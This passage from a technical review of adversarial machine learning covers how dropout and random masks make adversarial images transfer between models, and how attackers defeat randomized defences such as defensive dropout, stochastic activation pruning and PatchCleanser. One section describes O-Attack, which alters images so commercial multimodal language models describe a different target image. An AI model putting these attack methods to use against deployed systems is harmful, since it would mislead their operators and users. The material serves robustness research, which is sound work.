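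With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the attack fooled Inception v4 on 83.5% of images, compared with 41.6% for an ordinary momentum attack. Attacking the middle layer explains part of this gain, since an older attack that distorts the features without weighting them reached 60.3%. Wang, Guo and colleagues tested the masks more directly by replacing w with the gradient from the single unmasked image, and success fell by a wide margin in every comparison. The masks add computation, because the attack must compute 30 gradients before its ten steps.

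The attack sometimes succeeded less often on the surrogate but transferred better to other models. On the surrogate, Inception-ResNet v2, it succeeded on 89.2% of images, while the momentum attack succeeded on 99.3%. On ResNet-152, the same perturbations had success rates of 68.9% and 36.1%, respectively.

Wang, Guo and colleagues tried dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.5 and between 5 and 40 masks. More masks generally helped, with diminishing returns, and the researchers settled on 30. Middle layers worked best. They argue that early layers have not yet formed features of whole objects, while late layers are too specific to one network.

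### RaPA: dropping weights instead of activations

RaPA, an attack by Su and colleagues, is also called MCD. It uses DropConnect, which is like dropout but removes individual weights instead of the outputs of whole units. At each step, the attack makes five masked copies of the surrogate, computes a gradient through each, and moves along the average gradient. The masks cover the linear layers and the normalisation layers, which rescale and shift signals inside the network. Dropout rates ranged from 0.01 for a vision transformer to 0.05 for ResNet-50.

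RaPA is a targeted attack, which makes transfer harder because the other network has to give one particular wrong label. From ResNet-50 to six transformer-based models, RaPA had an average success rate of 45.0%, compared with 33.3% for the best earlier method. From DenseNet-121, the rates were 40.3% and 22.8%. All the methods used the same number of passes per step.

The choice of layers mattered a great deal. These are the average success rates on 16 targets with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

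| Layers with random masks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Final linear layer only | 41.1% |
| Convolutional layers only | 65.1% |
| Normalisation layers only | 72.1% |
| Normalisation and linear layers | 72.4% |
| All of these layers | 69.2% |

Almost all the benefit on ResNet-50 therefore comes from the normalisation layers, where a single scale parameter multiplies an entire channel of activations. Setting that parameter to zero leaves only a constant in the channel, so for this network RaPA is closer to dropping whole channels than to removing scattered weights. On a vision transformer, masking only the linear layers (63.9%) worked better than masking only the normalisation layers (58.6%).

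As the dropout rate rises, the masked copies differ more from each other but become less accurate. Su and colleagues measured both effects on ResNet-50. Transfer was best at a rate of 0.05, the middle of the tested range of 0.01 to 0.09.

Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. They expand the average loss in the dropout rate p and conclude that the masks add a penalty on the parameters' importance:

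½p(1 − p) · Σ θᵢ²·∂²L/∂θᵢ²

The derivation expands around the full weights, as *PerNodeDrop* does, even though unscaled masks shrink the weights on average. The formula therefore omits a first-order term, −p·Σ θᵢ·∂L/∂θᵢ, which is not negligible next to the term it keeps. It also penalises total importance regardless of how concentrated that importance is, so two parameters with importances 2 and 2 get the same penalty as two with 4 and 0.

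To show that RaPA spreads importance more evenly, Su and colleagues report a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when all values are equal. RaPA averaged 0.08 and the seven other attacks between 0.12 and 0.33. But Su and colleagues first took the exponential of each importance value, so the coefficient depends on how large the values are. Importances of 1 and 9 give a coefficient of 0.50, while 0.01 and 0.09, which have the same ratio, give 0.02. The coefficient also predicts transfer poorly. The attack with the highest coefficient, 0.33, succeeded on 24.8% of the transformer tests, whereas one with a coefficient of 0.12 succeeded on 17.1%.

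RaPA's advantage shrinks when the attacker has several real surrogates. With ResNet-50 alone, RaPA reached 45.0% on the transformer-based models, and CFM, an attack that mixes in features from other images, reached 32.2%. With five different networks, RaPA reached 63.3% and CFM reached 60.7%. Random masks seem most useful as a substitute for networks the attacker doesn't have.

Su and colleagues also tested Ghost Networks on ResNet-50, where it averaged 29.7% on the 16 targets. That version scales skip connections, so the result can't be used to compare dropping activations with dropping weights. Random resizing alone averaged 42.0%. The Ghost Networks attack also included resizing, so its lower score suggests that its settings did not suit targeted attacks.

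### Dropout in an attack on multimodal models

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) used dropout to attack language models that also accept images. The attack, O-Attack, alters a source image so that a model describes it as if it were a different, target image. For example, an altered butterfly photograph led models to describe a person in bed with cats. The surrogates are three versions of CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into vectors and places matching pairs close together.

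At each of 300 steps, O-Attack draws new dropout rates for the attention weights and feed-forward layers in each surrogate, uniformly between zero and a cap. During the attack, the cap rises from 0.10 to 0.15 for the largest surrogate and from 0.05 to 0.10 for the other two.

The attack then makes ten randomly cropped views of the image and passes each through the three surrogates with fresh masks. This gives 30 scores for how closely the altered image matches the target image, averaged over several late layers. Another 30 scores compare the image with captions of the target and the source. For each kind of score, the attack maximises

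mean − λ · variance

where λ sets the strength of the penalty on disagreement. Suppose λ is 1 and there are only three scores. Scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.50. Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 have a higher mean, about 0.53, but their variance of 0.08 lowers the result to 0.45. The attack therefore prefers the perturbation that works equally well in all three cases. The variance includes differences between surrogates, crops and captions as well as between dropout masks, so it isn't a measure of dropout uncertainty alone.

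The full attack succeeded 81.4% of the time on six commercial models, compared with 71.2% without dropout. An attack succeeded if a language model rated the descriptions of the altered image and the target image as more than 0.5 similar on a scale from 0 to 1. The masks add almost no computation, so dropout raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points with nearly the same amount of computation. The gain was 18 points on GPT-5.4 but only about 3 on Kimi K2.5. Removing the guidance from captions lowered the success rate more than removing dropout did, by about 17 points on average.

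Three other dropout schedules helped much less, reaching 72.7%, 74.0% and 75.8%, only 1.5 to 4.6 points better than no dropout. One of them used the same caps in reverse order, starting high and ending low. Nie and colleagues conclude that the masks should grow stronger during the attack. However, they did not test a constant cap, and chance may explain part of the difference. The success rates on individual models are whole percentages for these alternatives but not for the full attack, which suggests that the alternatives were tested on fewer images, perhaps 100. With 100 images, a success rate of 75% on one model has a standard error of about 4 points.

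### Attacks that use dropout to measure uncertainty

Tuna and colleagues have proposed attacks that use the same masks to manipulate the model's apparent uncertainty. These attacks change the input to raise or lower the spread of the model's outputs under Monte Carlo dropout. Liu and colleagues (2019) used model uncertainty to make universal perturbations, each meant to fool a network on many different images.

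Maximizing uncertainty and maximizing average loss can lead to different perturbations. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under two masks, and another gives 0.2 under both. Maximizing uncertainty selects the first, because the second has no spread, while maximizing average loss selects the second, with a loss of 1.61 against 1.20.

Lowering the uncertainty can help an attacker who already has a wrong prediction avoid detectors that treat a wide spread as a warning. O-Attack also penalises spread, but in scores from the attacker's surrogate models, because agreement between the surrogates is supposed to make the perturbation work on a model the attacker has never seen.

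### How much to drop

The best dropout rate depends heavily on where the attacker applies the mask.

| Attack | What the mask removes | Dropout rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost Networks | Activations throughout an Inception network | 0.006 to 0.012 |
| RaPA | Parameters of linear and normalisation layers | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| O-Attack | Attention weights and feed-forward outputs | Random, up to a cap of 0.05 to 0.15 |
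| Input dropout | Pixels of the altered image | 0.1, or 0.4 to 0.5 for denoising targets |
| Feature importance-aware attack | Pixels of the original image | 0.2 to 0.3, or 0.1 for adversarially trained targets |

Masks on the image can be stronger because the attack applies them only once, before the first layer, and image classifiers tolerate missing pixels well. In the input-dropout study, accuracy and loss on ordinary images barely changed at dropout rates up to 0.5.

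That 2021 study also found that the best dropout rate depends on the target network. The attack drops random pixels from the altered image before each of 50 gradient steps. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, a rate of 0.1 worked best on three undefended networks and on three networks from ensemble adversarial training, in which the defender trains on adversarial examples made for other networks. Rates of 0.4 or 0.5 worked best on three "denoising" networks, which are harder to fool.

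One possible reason is that a higher dropout rate forces the attack to give up fine patterns that need many neighbouring pixels. A network that filters noise from its internal features may remove such patterns anyway, so the attacker loses little by giving them up. Fine patterns still work against an undefended network, so losing them weakens the attack. But one of the three denoising networks is named "ResNet152 Baseline", which suggests that it has no denoising layers. In that case, the higher rate may depend more on how robust the targets are, or how much they differ from the surrogate, than on denoising.

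The evidence for any such rule is weak. Even with four surrogates together, input dropout fooled the denoising networks only about 10% of the time. At that rate, the standard error with 1,000 images is about one percentage point, so small differences between rates mean little. Some of the successes may also be images that the networks misclassify without any attack.

Later results don't show that harder targets need higher dropout rates. Wang, Guo and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with a best rate of 0.2 to 0.3 on undefended networks and about 0.1 on adversarially trained ones. Their masks act on the original image and only select features, so the two methods need not have the same best rate. They did not test denoising networks. Su and colleagues tested RaPA against a denoising defence, where it succeeded 25.7% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the next best attack, but they chose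 one rate for each surrogate and used it on every target.

The input-dropout study gives better evidence that masks reduce overfitting to the surrogate. Without dropout, success against the ensemble-trained networks rose and then fell as the attack took more steps. With dropout, it was 15.5% higher after 200 steps than after 10. The study's main gains are less reliable because the older attacks ran for 10 steps and the versions with dropout ran for 50.

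### Do these methods work by reducing cooperation between pixels?

Wang, Ren and colleagues offer a single explanation for why different methods improve transfer. They define the interaction between two perturbed pixels as the change in one pixel's Shapley value when the other is present instead of absent. A positive interaction means the pixels do more damage together than separately. On this account, strong positive interaction is a sign that the attack has fitted a pattern that works only in the surrogate.

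They found that weaker interactions correlated with better transfer in experiments with two ResNets and two DenseNets. For each pair of surrogate and target, they varied the attack's settings and stopped every attack when its perturbation reached the same L2 size. They then added a penalty on interactions to the attack's objective, and transfer improved. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the penalty changes the supposed cause directly.

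*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* extends the account to Ghost Networks, the feature importance-aware attack and ten other methods. It argues that all twelve reduce interactions, but notes that some do not reduce them for every input. Removing the steps that worked against the reduction usually improved transfer further.

Dropout on the perturbation favours pixels that work without each other, but dropout inside the network does not necessarily do so. Suppose a hidden unit responds only when two pixels change together, and the loss rises in proportion to its output. If the attack drops this unit at random and divides its output by the keep probability when it is kept, the average loss and the interaction between the two pixels stay the same. Any change in the interaction has to come from non-linear layers after the mask, and its size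 and even its direction could vary between networks.

The comparisons also control the size of the perturbations but not how much damage they do to the surrogate. If one perturbation causes 10% less damage than another for every subset of pixels, all its interactions are also 10% weaker. A method that only fits the surrogate less closely could therefore show weaker interactions even if they are not why it transfers better. The penalty experiment does not fully rule this out, because the penalty may also loosen the fit. An average over all pairs can also hide strong cooperation, because a pair with an interaction of +3 cancels a pair with −3.

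Another difficulty is that attacks with more steps can transfer better, even though they tend to have stronger interactions and so should transfer worse. In the input-dropout study, going from 10 to 50 steps raised success on undefended networks by an average of 6.9%, even without dropout. This doesn't clearly refute the interaction explanation, because the extra steps also let more pixels reach the limit of 16, and larger perturbations generally do more damage.

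The proposed cause of the correlation also applies only to untargeted attacks. According to *Proving Common Mechanisms*, the correlation arises because different networks may rank different wrong labels just below the correct one, so an untargeted attack pushes towards a label that suits only the surrogate. In a targeted attack, the attacker fixes the label, so this cause is absent. But RaPA's masks help most in targeted attacks. In untargeted attacks, older methods already succeed about 98% of the time, which leaves little room for improvement.

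The account also leaves out some methods that work well. For example, the twelve do not include random resizing of the image. In experiments by Wang, Guo and colleagues, resizing raised the momentum attack's success rate from 41.6% to 64.6% when images crafted on Inception v3 were used against Inception v4.

Weaker interactions within the perturbation, less reliance on a few parameters and greater variety among surrogates may all accompany better transfer, and the experiments so far do not separate them. A useful test would compare perturbations made with and without network dropout, matched for size and for effect on the surrogate. If those made with dropout still transferred better but had equally strong interactions, weaker interactions could not explain the difference.

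## Attacks on defences that drop or mask at random

Some defences drop units or hide parts of the image at random each time the model runs. The attacker then computes each gradient on one random version of the model, but the finished perturbation has to fool another. Several such defences seemed to make models much more robust in their first tests, but attacks with more steps or more samples removed much of that gain.

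### Defensive dropout

Wang and colleagues train a network with dropout on its first fully connected layer, at the rate that gives the best accuracy. They then freeze the weights and raise the test-time dropout rate until accuracy falls as far as the defender will accept.

Their main test used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label t. It minimises

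size(δ) + c · max( Z_other − Z_t, −κ )

Here Z_t is the network's score for label t before the scores become probabilities, and Z_other is the highest score of any other label. The constant c balances the two terms. Once Z_t exceeds Z_other by κ, widening the gap further doesn't help the attack.

On MNIST, with a training dropout rate of 0.3, the attack success rate fell as follows:

| Dropout rate at test time | Attack success rate |
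|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 24.66% |
| 0.3 | 24.00% |
| 0.5 | 13.89% |

The highest dropout rate lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 0.8%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, defensive dropout cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 43.33%.

On MNIST, most of the protection came from the lowest dropout rate, which removes about 20 of the layer's 200 units. This suggests that the perturbations were fragile. An attack that minimises the size of the perturbation stops just past the point where the label changes, so a slightly different sub-network can easily change it back. If new masks shift the target label's lead with a standard deviation of 1, a perturbation with an average lead of 0.1 succeeds 54% of the time, while one with an average lead of 2 succeeds 98% of the time. An attacker can require a larger lead by raising κ, but Wang and colleagues don't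 report the value they used or any tests of other values.

Their attacker knew which layer used dropout and at what rates, and computed gradients on sub-networks drawn the same way. But they do not describe averaging gradients over several sub-networks in one step. They attribute the defence's success to the variance of the gradients, which grew with the test dropout rate in a sample of 50 gradients. If they are right, averaging should weaken the defence, because it reduces that variance.

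Their test with the fast gradient sign method also shows that training with dropout can account for much of the effect. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 32.48% of the time on a network trained without dropout. Training with a dropout rate of 0.5 reduced this to 15.87% without masks at test time, and adding the masks reduced it only slightly further, to 13.89%.

### Stochastic activation pruning

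Dhillon and colleagues introduced stochastic activation pruning, which keeps large activations more often than small ones. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) contrasts it with defensive dropout, which drops all units with equal probability and also applies dropout during training.

For each layer, the method makes r random draws. If an activation accounts for a share p of the layer's total absolute activation, each draw selects it with probability p. It survives if at least one draw selects it, so its keep probability is

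q = 1 − (1 − p)ʳ

The method divides each surviving activation by its survival probability, q, to preserve the average. In a layer with 1,000 activations and 1,000 draws, an activation of average size survives 63% of the time. One ten times larger almost always survives, and one ten times smaller survives about 10% of the time.

Dhillon and colleagues applied this to a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, with as many draws as activations in each layer. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 89.8% to 83.3%. They then ran an attack much like PGD, changing each pixel value by at most 1, 2 or 4 out of 255. The table shows the remaining accuracy.

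| Model under attack | Source of the gradients | Limit 1 | Limit 2 | Limit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 66.3% | 50.1% | 31.0% |
| Pruned at random | Pruned, 10 samples per step | 82.0% | 80.2% | 76.7% |
| Pruned at random | Original | 75.2% | 67.0% | 50.8% |

The attack did more damage to the pruned model when it used gradients from the original, unpruned network, which Dhillon and colleagues attribute to noise in the sampled gradients. The pruning preserves each activation's average in the layer where it acts, so the original network gives a biased but fairly close estimate of the average gradient, with no sampling noise. Averaging over ten samples of the pruned network gives a much less biased but noisier estimate.

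The attack also computed few gradients over which to average out the noise. Each step changed a pixel by 1, so with a limit of 4 the attack took four steps and used 40 gradients in all. Computation was a constraint because one backward pass for 512 images took about 20 seconds on eight GPUs.

Dhillon and colleagues ran single-step attacks with up to 1,000 samples, and using more samples reduced accuracy further. Even with 1,000 samples, the pruned model was more accurate than the original at perturbation limits of 1 and 2. This was still a weak test, because a single-step attack cannot adjust its direction along the way.

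Dhillon and colleagues also tried ordinary dropout at test time and found little benefit, whether or not the network had trained with it. This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' results. Dhillon and colleagues averaged 100 samples per gradient in their attacks, which may explain the difference, although the networks and the type of attack also differed.

### How attackers overcame the randomness

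In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs. One of them used dropout at test time and treated disagreement between the sub-networks as a sign of an attack. A perturbation has to make the sub-networks agree on a wrong label to evade this kind of detector, so the attacker optimises it against many random masks.

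Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke stochastic activation pruning in 2018 with EOT, which averages gradients over the defence's randomness. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) reports that the attack took 500 steps with 10 samples each and succeeded on every image. Dhillon and colleagues had also averaged 10 samples per step when they tested the defence. The main difference was that they took far fewer steps, and so used at most 40 gradients in total, compared with 5,000. Their perturbation limit of 4 was also half the limit of 8 common in CIFAR-10 tests.

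This makes Wang and colleagues' comparison of the two defences look weaker. They reported that the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded 77.78% of the time against stochastic activation pruning and 43.33% of the time against defensive dropout. The EOT attack's 100% success shows that an attacker could do better than 77.78%, though Wang and colleagues' attack was targeted and therefore harder. The 43.33% may also be due more to the attack than to the defence.

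### The attacker's sample count

In *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, Däubener and Fischer (2022) varied the number of samples separately for the attacker and the defender. Their models included two wide ResNets for CIFAR-10, with dropout rates of 0.3 and 0.6. They also trained a Bayesian network, which draws its weights from a learned distribution, on Fashion-MNIST's small clothing images.

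Their analysis starts with a linear model. Let the margin be the correct label's score minus that of a wrong label, and let g be the gradient of the margin in the version of the model that makes the prediction. If α is the angle between the perturbation and −g, the attack succeeds once the length of the perturbation exceeds

margin / ( ‖g‖ · cos α )

With a margin of 2 and a gradient of length 4, a perturbation in exactly the right direction needs a length of 0.5. If the perturbation is at an angle α to that direction and cos α is 0.25, the required length is 2. If cos α is zero or negative, no length is enough.

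The attacker can improve the direction by averaging. Suppose μ is the mean gradient and V is the variance of a single sampled gradient, summed over all the pixels. If the noise is spread over many pixels, the average of k samples makes an angle with μ whose cosine is about

‖μ‖ / √( ‖μ‖² + V/k )

The number of samples an attack needs therefore depends on the ratio of V to ‖μ‖², so no fixed number is enough for every defence. If V is 99 times ‖μ‖², the cosine is 0.10 with one sample, 0.30 with 10, 0.71 with 100 and 0.95 with 1,000. If V equals ‖μ‖², the cosine is 0.71 with one sample.

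Däubener and Fischer also found that accuracy under attack fell as the number of samples rose. They used a single-step attack with 1, 5, 10 or 100 samples, and 1,000 for some models. The number of samples beyond which the attack improved little varied by model. For the ResNet with a dropout rate of 0.3, using more than five samples made little difference. For the Bayesian network, the gains became very small only between 100 and 1,000 samples. In a further test on CIFAR-100, using a network with only its last layer Bayesian, accuracy under attack was 48.0% with one sample, 45.0% with five and 43.9% with ten.

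They also ran PGD for 100 steps, drawing new samples at each step. This was stronger than the single-step attack, and more samples per step still helped. Even with one sample per step, this attack uses 100 random versions of the model, so comparing attacks only by samples per step can be misleading.

### The defender's sample count

A defender can also average several random predictions before choosing a label. This seems to help the attacker, since it makes the defended model more predictable. Däubener and Fischer tested it on the dropout ResNets, keeping the attacker's sample count at 100:

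| Predictions averaged by the defender | Rate 0.3, ordinary images | Rate 0.3, under attack | Rate 0.6, ordinary images | Rate 0.6, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 42.6% | 92.7% | 47.2% |
| 5 | 92.6% | 42.7% | 93.5% | 47.0% |
| 10 | 92.7% | 42.7% | 93.6% | 47.0% |
| 100 | 92.7% | 42.8% | 93.7% | 47.0% |

Averaging the defender's predictions slightly improved accuracy on ordinary images and barely changed accuracy under attack. With fewer samples, the defender's gradient points further away from the perturbation, but it is also longer, and the two effects cancel. In a linear model, the expected change in the margin is the mean gradient times the perturbation, however many predictions the defender averages.

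Däubener and Fischer conclude that an attacker cannot fully overcome the randomness even with unlimited samples, because the defender's next draw remains unknown. This is true of any single prediction. In the linear case, however, an attacker who knows μ already has the direction that lowers the expected margin most. The unknown draw makes the margin vary around its expected value, but this variation is small if the defender averages 100 predictions.

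Some of the remaining robustness must therefore have another source. The ResNet with a dropout rate of 0.6 had a shorter mean gradient than the one with a rate of 0.3 (0.060 against 0.071). A shorter mean gradient makes a model harder to attack even when the attacker estimates it perfectly. Randomness in training can produce a smoother model, and that benefit would remain however many samples the attacker took.

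### Noise on the model's output

Park, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Output Randomization*, add Gaussian noise to the model's output instead of dropping units. They aimed this defence at black-box attackers, who estimate each slope from two queries:

( L(x + h) − L(x − h) ) / 2h

The step h was 0.0001, so dividing by 2h multiplies any noise by 5,000. If the noise in each loss has a standard deviation of 0.01, the error in the estimated slope has a standard deviation of about 71. Reducing that standard deviation to 0.1 by averaging would take about 500,000 pairs of queries. On ImageNet, noise with a variance of 0.01 cut the success rate of one query-based attack from 100% to 2%.

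A white-box attacker avoids this problem because backpropagation does not divide by a small step. The noise enters after the last layer, so the network's own derivatives stay exact and the noise only changes how the loss weights them. Park and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack averaging over 10, 50 or 100 samples and found that a small number was enough to overcome the defence. Dropout inside the network changes the derivatives themselves, so these sample counts may not apply to it.

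Their black-box tests also show that the effect of averaging depends on the optimiser. Averaging did not make the attack effective with Adam, a popular optimiser, but it did with Newton's method on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A tester who tried only Adam could have wrongly concluded that the defence resists averaging.

In a separate defence, Park and colleagues added the noise only during training. A wide ResNet trained this way kept 88.07% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but 0% against PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss. The trained model has no randomness, so averaging over more samples alone would not have revealed this weakness.

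### More steps or more samples

Gao and colleagues asked whether attackers need EOT at all. They calculated the number of gradients an attack computes by multiplying its steps by the samples per step, then compared different ways of dividing the same total between steps and samples.

Their first example was a defence that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. With 50 gradients in total, an untargeted attack succeeded on every image, whether it took 10 steps with five samples each or 50 steps with one. Targeted attacks succeeded on 99.0% of images in both settings.

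They then repeated published attacks on five stochastic defences, using one sample per step. The attack on stochastic activation pruning still succeeded on every image after 500 steps, with a tenth of the original number of gradients. The attacks on the other four defences had success rates of 96.1% to 100%. In the most extreme case, 40,000 single-sample steps replaced 100 steps of 1,000 samples each, and the attack had a success rate of 98.4%.

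Small steps are part of the reason this works. Suppose a pixel may change by up to 8 in either direction. With steps of 2, it can cross its whole range in eight steps, so its final value depends mostly on the last few gradients. With steps of 0.1, crossing takes 160 steps, so the errors in many gradients can cancel. Gao and colleagues reduced the step size in several of their single-sample attacks.

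Gao and colleagues found that averaging gradients within each step became more useful as the noise increased. They tested this on randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to the image and takes a majority vote over many predictions. With a noise standard deviation of 0.25, PGD without averaging did well if it ran for enough steps. At 0.5, a targeted attack with 100 steps of ten samples succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps of one sample. Targeted attacks generally gained more from averaging than untargeted ones, probably because they need a more accurate gradient. Asymmetric noise can make averaging more useful still, since PGD uses only the sign of each gradient.

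A fair test of a stochastic defence therefore has to vary both numbers and the step size. If the attack's success rate is still rising at the largest budget, the measured robustness is only an upper limit.

### Why randomness costs accuracy

Random draws can hinder an attacker only if they sometimes change the model's answers, and some of those changes are errors on ordinary images. Training the model to tolerate the randomness restores accuracy but removes the protection.

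Gao and colleagues prove this trade-off for a simple model. Each input is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The undefended classifier predicts the class from the sign of the input. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and variance σ², which shifts inputs to the right by 1 on average. Training corrects for the shift by moving the decision boundary to 1, and a majority vote over many draws then removes the remaining randomness.

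The table shows the results for σ = 1 and an attacker who can move the input by 0.5. The second column of figures gives the measure Gao and colleagues use, which is the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. The last column gives the share of all inputs that the model classifies correctly under attack.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Correct inputs that stay correct | All inputs correct under attack |
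|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random defence, no retraining | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random defence, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, with a majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The last column shows that the defence never helps overall, since the classifier gets more inputs wrong with it than without it, even under attack. The defence looks better on Gao and colleagues' measure, in the middle column, because that measure leaves out the many inputs near the boundary that are already wrong before the attack. The benefit on this measure is largest before retraining and disappears as the classifier adapts to the noise.

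Experiments on real images show a similar trade-off. Gao and colleagues tested BaRT, a defence that applies several random transformations in a row, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Fine-tuning the model on transformed images raised its accuracy above 90%, but the attack success rate rose to nearly 100%. Against randomized smoothing with strong noise, targeted attacks almost never worked before fine-tuning but worked much more often afterwards.

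This also supports Dhillon and colleagues' guess that ordinary dropout did so little in their tests because training with dropout teaches all the sub-networks to behave alike. Defensive dropout relies on the same kind of training to stay accurate at test time, so better training may weaken the protection its masks provide.

Gao and colleagues note that randomness can still hinder an attacker who can make only a few queries or does not know the transformations. Randomized smoothing can also certify a prediction, which means guaranteeing that no perturbation below a given size changes the majority vote. This certificate does not depend on how well any particular attack performs.

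### Diffusion purification

DiffPure, also from 2022, cleans the image with a diffusion model before classification. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic images in many small steps. The defence adds noise to the input and then runs the model to remove it, in the hope that this also removes the perturbation.

Gao and colleagues class DiffPure as one of the random pre-processing defences they study, so they expect the same trade-off to apply. They did not test it in their main experiments, and they warn that its complexity and heavy computation make its robustness hard to assess. If one purification runs the diffusion model 100 times, an attack with 100 steps and ten samples per step needs 100,000 forward passes through that model, plus the backward passes. Using fewer steps or samples would save time but risks repeating the problem with the 40-gradient test of stochastic activation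 pruning.

### Matching the defence's masks

An attacker who uses EOT has to draw masks from the defender's distribution, which for dropout means using the same layers, rate and scaling. Stochastic activation pruning is harder to imitate with fixed masks because its keep probabilities depend on the activations. The activations change as the perturbation grows, so the attacker has to recompute the probabilities at every step.

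To see what the wrong rate can do, suppose the attack needs to raise a score by more than 1.5, and the network divides the outputs of surviving units by their keep probability. Perturbation A adds 3 to the score through a single hidden unit, while perturbation B adds 0.17 through each of ten units, for a total of 1.7.

| Dropout rate | A succeeds | B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 62% |

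An attacker who samples at a rate of 0.05 prefers A, but B works better against a defender who uses a rate of 0.5. Drawing more samples at 0.05 would only make the attacker more certain of A.

The attacker should also match the way the defender combines predictions. Däubener and Fischer's models average their outputs, so their attack differentiates the loss of the averaged output. Averaging the losses makes more sense against a defender who uses one random prediction at a time. Neither average exactly matches a majority vote, which depends only on the number of wrong votes.

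A mismatched gradient is sometimes the better choice when the budget is small, because reducing noise can matter more than removing bias. In Dhillon and colleagues' test, gradients from the unpruned network beat ten matched samples because they had no noise. As the budget grows, the noise in the matched estimate shrinks towards zero, but the bias in the mismatched estimate remains.

An attacker could also combine EOT with an unrelated mask, for example one that hides random parts of the perturbation while the defender drops hidden units. This might favour perturbations that rely less on particular pixels, or help an attacker who is unsure of the defence's settings. But it makes each gradient noisier, and the average is no longer the defender's loss. If the extra mask adds as much variance as the defence does, the attacker needs twice as many samples for the same precision. The EOT studies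 covered here did not test this combination, so any benefit over taking more samples matched to the defence is unproven.

### DorPatch and occlusion masks

*DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows how much an attacker can gain from masks that resemble the defence's. It attacks PatchCleanser, which protects against adversarial patches by covering parts of the image. PatchCleanser slides a square mask over 36 positions by default and classifies the image each time. If all the predictions agree, it accepts the label. Otherwise, it adds a second mask to each masked image and uses the new predictions to choose the label. If the predictions agree in both rounds, it certifies the label as robust.

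PatchCleanser assumes that one mask can cover the whole patch. DorPatch breaks this assumption by spreading small groups of altered pixels across the image. It also uses a technique that He and colleagues call image dropout. At every step, it makes 128 copies of the altered image, removes one or two random squares from each, and optimises the perturbation on all the copies together. Each square covers 1.5% to 12% of the image. Like PatchCleanser's masks, a square removes both the perturbation and the original content beneath it.

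The table shows robust accuracy on ImageNet when DorPatch could alter 3% of the image. The attack's density regularisation spreads the altered pixels evenly.

| Attack | No defence | PatchCleanser, 3% mask | PatchCleanser, 6% mask | PatchCleanser, 12% mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DorPatch | 4.4% | 10.2% | 9.8% | 11.2% |
| Without density regularisation | 4.7% | 9.0% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Without image dropout | 4.7% | 86.7% | 89.8% | 89.1% |

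The attack worked against PatchCleanser only with image dropout, which made almost no difference when there was no defence. Spreading the pixels was not enough by itself. RP2, an older attack that also uses scattered patches, left PatchCleanser with 56% to 63% accuracy at the same pixel budget.

Image dropout also led PatchCleanser to certify wrong labels for 38% to 50% of the images, depending on the mask size, compared with none without image dropout. The certificate remains mathematically valid, but it covers only patches that fit under one mask.

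DorPatch only approximates PatchCleanser's masks. It samples its squares at random, whereas PatchCleanser's masks follow a fixed grid, and He and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the defence's settings. Sampling a wide range of sizes and positions evidently covered the masks PatchCleanser used.

An average loss is also an imperfect objective because PatchCleanser requires predictions to agree across masks. If a perturbation survived each mask independently 99% of the time, it would survive all 36 single masks about 70% of the time, but all 630 pairs only about 0.2% of the time. DorPatch did far better than that, so its perturbations must have survived individual masks more reliably, or their failures must have been concentrated in a few images.

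The classifier must also give the masked copies the same wrong label. In an untargeted attack, it might label one copy "fountain" and another "bubble", and PatchCleanser would detect the disagreement. DorPatch therefore starts with an untargeted attack, finds the most common wrong label across the masked copies, and targets that label for the rest of the run.

The attack takes a lot of computation. With 128 copies per step and up to 5,000 steps in each of its two stages, it can require 1.28 million gradients for one image. He and colleagues found that adding copies helped little beyond a certain point, but they give no results for smaller numbers, so 128 may be more than the attack needs.

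They also tested a version of PatchCleanser that applies two masks at once in the first round. Robust accuracy rose by only four to six percentage points, to about 16%, when DorPatch altered 3% of the image. A defender could add more masks, but the number of combinations grows from 630 with two masks to 7,140 with three, and each requires another run of the classifier.

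## Attacks on defences whose gradients mislead

A deterministic defence can also stop PGD without removing the model's errors. EOT does not help against it, because every run gives the same gradient. Attackers need to know why the gradient fails before they add noise or masks, since averaging fixes only some of the causes.

### Four causes of failure

A gradient can vanish because the model is extremely confident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found this in classifiers trained on voting data. They often gave one label a probability of exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy depends on the wrong labels' probabilities, and those round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic once the correct label's score leads by about 100. Dropout masks help only if they bring the lead below that point, so cutting it from 150 to 120 leaves the gradient at zero. A simpler remedy is a loss that compares the scores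 before they become probabilities.

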